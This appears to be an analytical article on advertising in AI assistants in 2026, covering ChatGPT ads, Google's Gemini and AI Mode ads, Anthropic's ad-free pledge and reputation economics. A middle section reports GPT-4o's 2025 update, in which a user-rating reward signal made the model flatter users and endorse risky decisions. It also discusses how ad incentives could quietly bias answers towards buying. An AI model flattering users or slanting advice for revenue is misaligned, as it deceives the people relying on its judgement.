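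In January, under "long-term value", OpenAI also promised that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts user trust and experience ahead of revenue. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) used the same five headings, but its text under "long-term value" left out both statements and discussed helping people discover products. OpenAI has not withdrawn the January principles, and the February post refers back to them, so the omission may only be a matter of drafting. But of everything OpenAI promised, these two statements came closest to ruling out advertising's influence on how it trains and selects models, an influence that a separate ad system can't prevent.

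OpenAI changed how it chooses ads early on, and was already using past chats when the test began. By the end of August it was offering "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means an advertiser supplies a list of people to reach. In February, OpenAI had mentioned guardrails against narrow targeting, and it hasn't explained in detail how custom audiences fit with them.

*ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in October that it was testing ads in the processing time between prompts. The new position also matters because people see these ads before they read the advice, whereas they see ads below the answer afterward. In the study by Ai and colleagues, people liked ads before the answer least. The format also gives OpenAI a small reason to tolerate slow answers, although it has much stronger reasons to make ChatGPT fast. None of this breaks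 the promise that ads don't influence answers.

Payment by outcome creates a less visible incentive. Advertisers can install a "pixel", a piece of code on their website that reports when someone who clicked an ad goes on to buy. OpenAI's ad system needs this information to find likely buyers. But OpenAI could also use it to learn which kinds of conversation end in a sale, which a company would need to know to tune its answers towards selling. There is no evidence that OpenAI uses it that way.

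OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. The phrase could mean Sponsored Agents or something closer to the answer. In June, Digiday's *OpenAI looks beyond a single ad format* described job listings that mentioned native, conversational, interactive and video ads. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday that an advice system has a "dual-alignment problem", because what earns users' trust is often incompatible with what advertisers value. He wasn't sure anyone could solve it.

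### How much money is at stake

OpenAI argues that ads fund access for people who can't pay. In January its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). This is a serious argument, since most ChatGPT users don't pay.

So far ads bring in one billion dollars a year from more than a billion weekly users, or less than a dollar per person. The total is about a twentieth of the $20 billion in revenue that *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives for OpenAI in 2025. Google's advertising business was worth $265 billion a year in January, according to Goldman.

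OpenAI's ad revenue is probably below what it hoped for. Goldman also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI expected "low billions" of dollars from ads in 2026. In August its ad revenue grew by more than 25% in a few weeks, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. If annualised revenue was $1 billion in August and grew by 25% every month from February to December, the total for the year would be about $0.9 billion. A new business that misses an ambitious target has more reason to try stronger formats, though one growing this fast can also wait.

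### What rivals said, and what they did

Google began the year as the company without ads in its assistant. On 8 December 2025 Dan Taylor, its vice-president for ads, denied a report that Google had told clients to expect ads in the Gemini app in 2026. He wrote that the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that". Marketers immediately seized on the word "current", according to PPC Land's *Why Google won't put ads in Gemini*.

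Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, said much the same at Davos in January, according to 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates ‘no plans’ for Gemini ads*. He was surprised that OpenAI had moved so early and suggested that "maybe they feel they need to make more revenue", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026). He also gave a reason unrelated to timing. Google already knows what people intend when they search and can help them with an ad, he said, whereas an assistant is "a very different construct", as Search Engine Journal reported.

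*Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that, by 5 December 2026, Google DeepMind was recruiting someone to work on ads in Gemini based on users' conversations. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) links the plan to slower growth in Google's advertising business. Google could still drop the idea despite the job listing. Taylor and Hassabis didn't break a promise, since they had only described their plans at the time.

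Hassabis's distinction between search and an assistant had already weakened by then. AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, sits between the two. In October Google expanded ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The same month it changed its privacy policy so that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape those ads (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*). Someone who has connected their email and asks AI Mode about vacuum cleaners could therefore get an ad influenced by an old receipt.

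Anthropic made a firmer commitment in February, when it pledged to keep Claude free of ads and ran a Super Bowl campaign with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The adverts showed an adviser interrupting a personal conversation to pitch a product. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that ads could become the main difference between AI brands.

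Altman called Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign dishonest, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. He had a point, because OpenAI had promised not to do what the adverts showed. Anthropic argued more carefully in its written pledge, *Claude is a space to think*, that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has built them into its revenue targets, and that boundaries then blur. The history of search supports this, and so does much of ChatGPT's first year of ads.

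Anthropic's current position matches the pledge. It filed to go public on 26 October, and the filing contains no sign of an ad product, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and came from subscriptions and usage fees.

That growth also means keeping the pledge has cost Anthropic little so far. It sells mainly to businesses, which would not want ads in their tools. A better test would come if growth slowed while the company still had to pay for the computing power it has ordered. Rijo puts those commitments at $269 billion or more, owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell advertising.

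Anthropic's structure gives it some room to resist financial pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't force Anthropic to sell ads. But its own leaders could still choose to, since neither these arrangements nor the pledge prevents it. Forrester predicted in February that Claude's ad-free status would be temporary, but ten months later Claude still has no ads.

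### Pressure that needs no advertiser

An assistant can drift from informing users towards pleasing them even when nobody is paying for influence. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them, and they posted replies in which it praised poor ideas and supported risky decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained how this happened in two posts over the following week. During training, it scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of agreement, and OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

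OpenAI's checks didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later said this was the wrong call.

Ad revenue could change ChatGPT's answers in the same way, as in the example where it answers a question about weak suction by comparing new vacuum cleaners. Users noticed the flattery within days because it was crude, but they would be much less likely to notice a slight bias towards buying.

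The episode also weakens any defence that relies on measuring trust. In a 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering AI replies as higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the assistant again. A company that tracked only trust could therefore see its scores rise while its answers got worse.

Ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do if a model has them. The first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous action. Under that version, OpenAI rated models from low to critical risk and could not release one that still scored high after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, on the borderline with low.

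The revised version no longer tracks persuasion. It tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided to deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations instead.

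These reasons are coherent. Slanted shopping advice would never have reached that threshold, so the old framework would not have protected the vacuum cleaner customer either. There is also no evidence that the change had anything to do with advertising, which OpenAI introduced nine months later. But the change removed the link between a model's measured persuasiveness and the decision to release it. The replacements regulate what users may do and how the model should behave, and none of them would stop a release because the model was too persuasive.

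Competition can loosen a company's rules as well as tighten them. The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

### Is trust worth more than the slant?

The best argument that the lines will hold is that OpenAI depends on its users' trust. People bring their decisions to ChatGPT because they think it is on their side, and OpenAI could lose far more than ads earn if someone proved that advertisers had paid for its answers. Advertising, at a twentieth of 2025 revenue, isn't yet worth endangering the subscriptions that bring in much of the rest. Breaking its public promise would also give the FTC a simple deception case against OpenAI.

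Rivals add to this. Anthropic has spent millions telling people that Claude has no ads. Forrester cites an analysis by Meltwater, a social media tracking firm, which found that Anthropic's adverts got a warmer response than OpenAI's.

But people may not act on that sentiment. When Forrester asked 409 users of AI answer services whether they would keep using free versions that carried ads, 83% said yes and 6% said they would switch to a paid version. The sample wasn't representative, and the question was about ads in general, not slanted answers. The survey still suggests that few customers would leave over gradual changes like those search engines made.

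Economists have studied when reputation keeps a seller honest. Klein and Leffler argued in 1981 that a firm will keep up its quality if the future profits it would lose by cheating exceed what it gains in the meantime. In a simple version, suppose a company gains G dollars a month from slanting its answers, the chance of exposure in any month is p, and exposure would cost L dollars. On average the slant lasts 1/p months, so, ignoring interest, it pays if

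G ÷ p > L.

If a slight slant earned a company $10 million a month and exposure would cost it $1 billion, cheating would be profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure was below 1% a month. At 0.5%, the company would earn an average of $2 billion before anyone found out. At 5%, it would earn $200 million, less than the cost of exposure. These numbers are invented, but they show why detection matters as much as the value of trust.

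Klein and Leffler assumed that customers discover poor quality soon after they buy. That works for a vacuum cleaner that breaks, but less well for advice. Someone who buys the £300 model on an assistant's recommendation, and likes it, will probably never learn that the £130 one would have been good enough. Outsiders would need thousands of answers to detect a two-point slant, so p, the chance of detection, is probably small for the kind of bias that Brin and Page worried about. But an employee could still expose it, so when many people have to keep the secret, p is higher than it would be if audits were the only way to find out.

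The gains, though, appear in next month's figures. A team that tests a fainter label sees clicks rise within days, while any loss of trust comes later and is hard to trace to the label. This can move a line without anyone deciding to deceive users. The FTC's allegations about Prime describe similar pressure at Amazon.

OpenAI also writes the rule, decides what counts as breaking it and measures the result. In August it reported that its measures of trust had "remained strong", but it hasn't published them or explained what they cover. Banks were in a similar position before 2003, and the bias in their research fell most at the firms that had to accept outside conditions.

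Both arguments make testable predictions. The belief that trust will protect answers would be hard to defend if a randomised test found that advertisers gain mentions while their campaigns are running. It would also be harder to defend if OpenAI qualified its statement that answers are independent of ads, put paid text inside an answer, or considered ad revenue when deciding which model to release. A series of label changes that each raised clicks would be weaker evidence against it.

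The pessimists would have to reconsider if advertising grew to a large share of OpenAI's revenue and independent tests large enough to detect a small slant in its answers kept finding none. It would also be evidence against their view if a company adopted a clearer label and accepted fewer clicks without a regulator asking. Google's retreat in 2020 is a partial example, though it came only after a public outcry.

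Google may soon provide a test of the argument about rivals. If it puts ads in Gemini and a noticeable number of people switch to an ad-free assistant, other companies will see that avoiding ads has commercial value. If hardly anyone switches, Anthropic's pledge will depend mostly on its leaders' convictions and on how well the rest of its business is doing.
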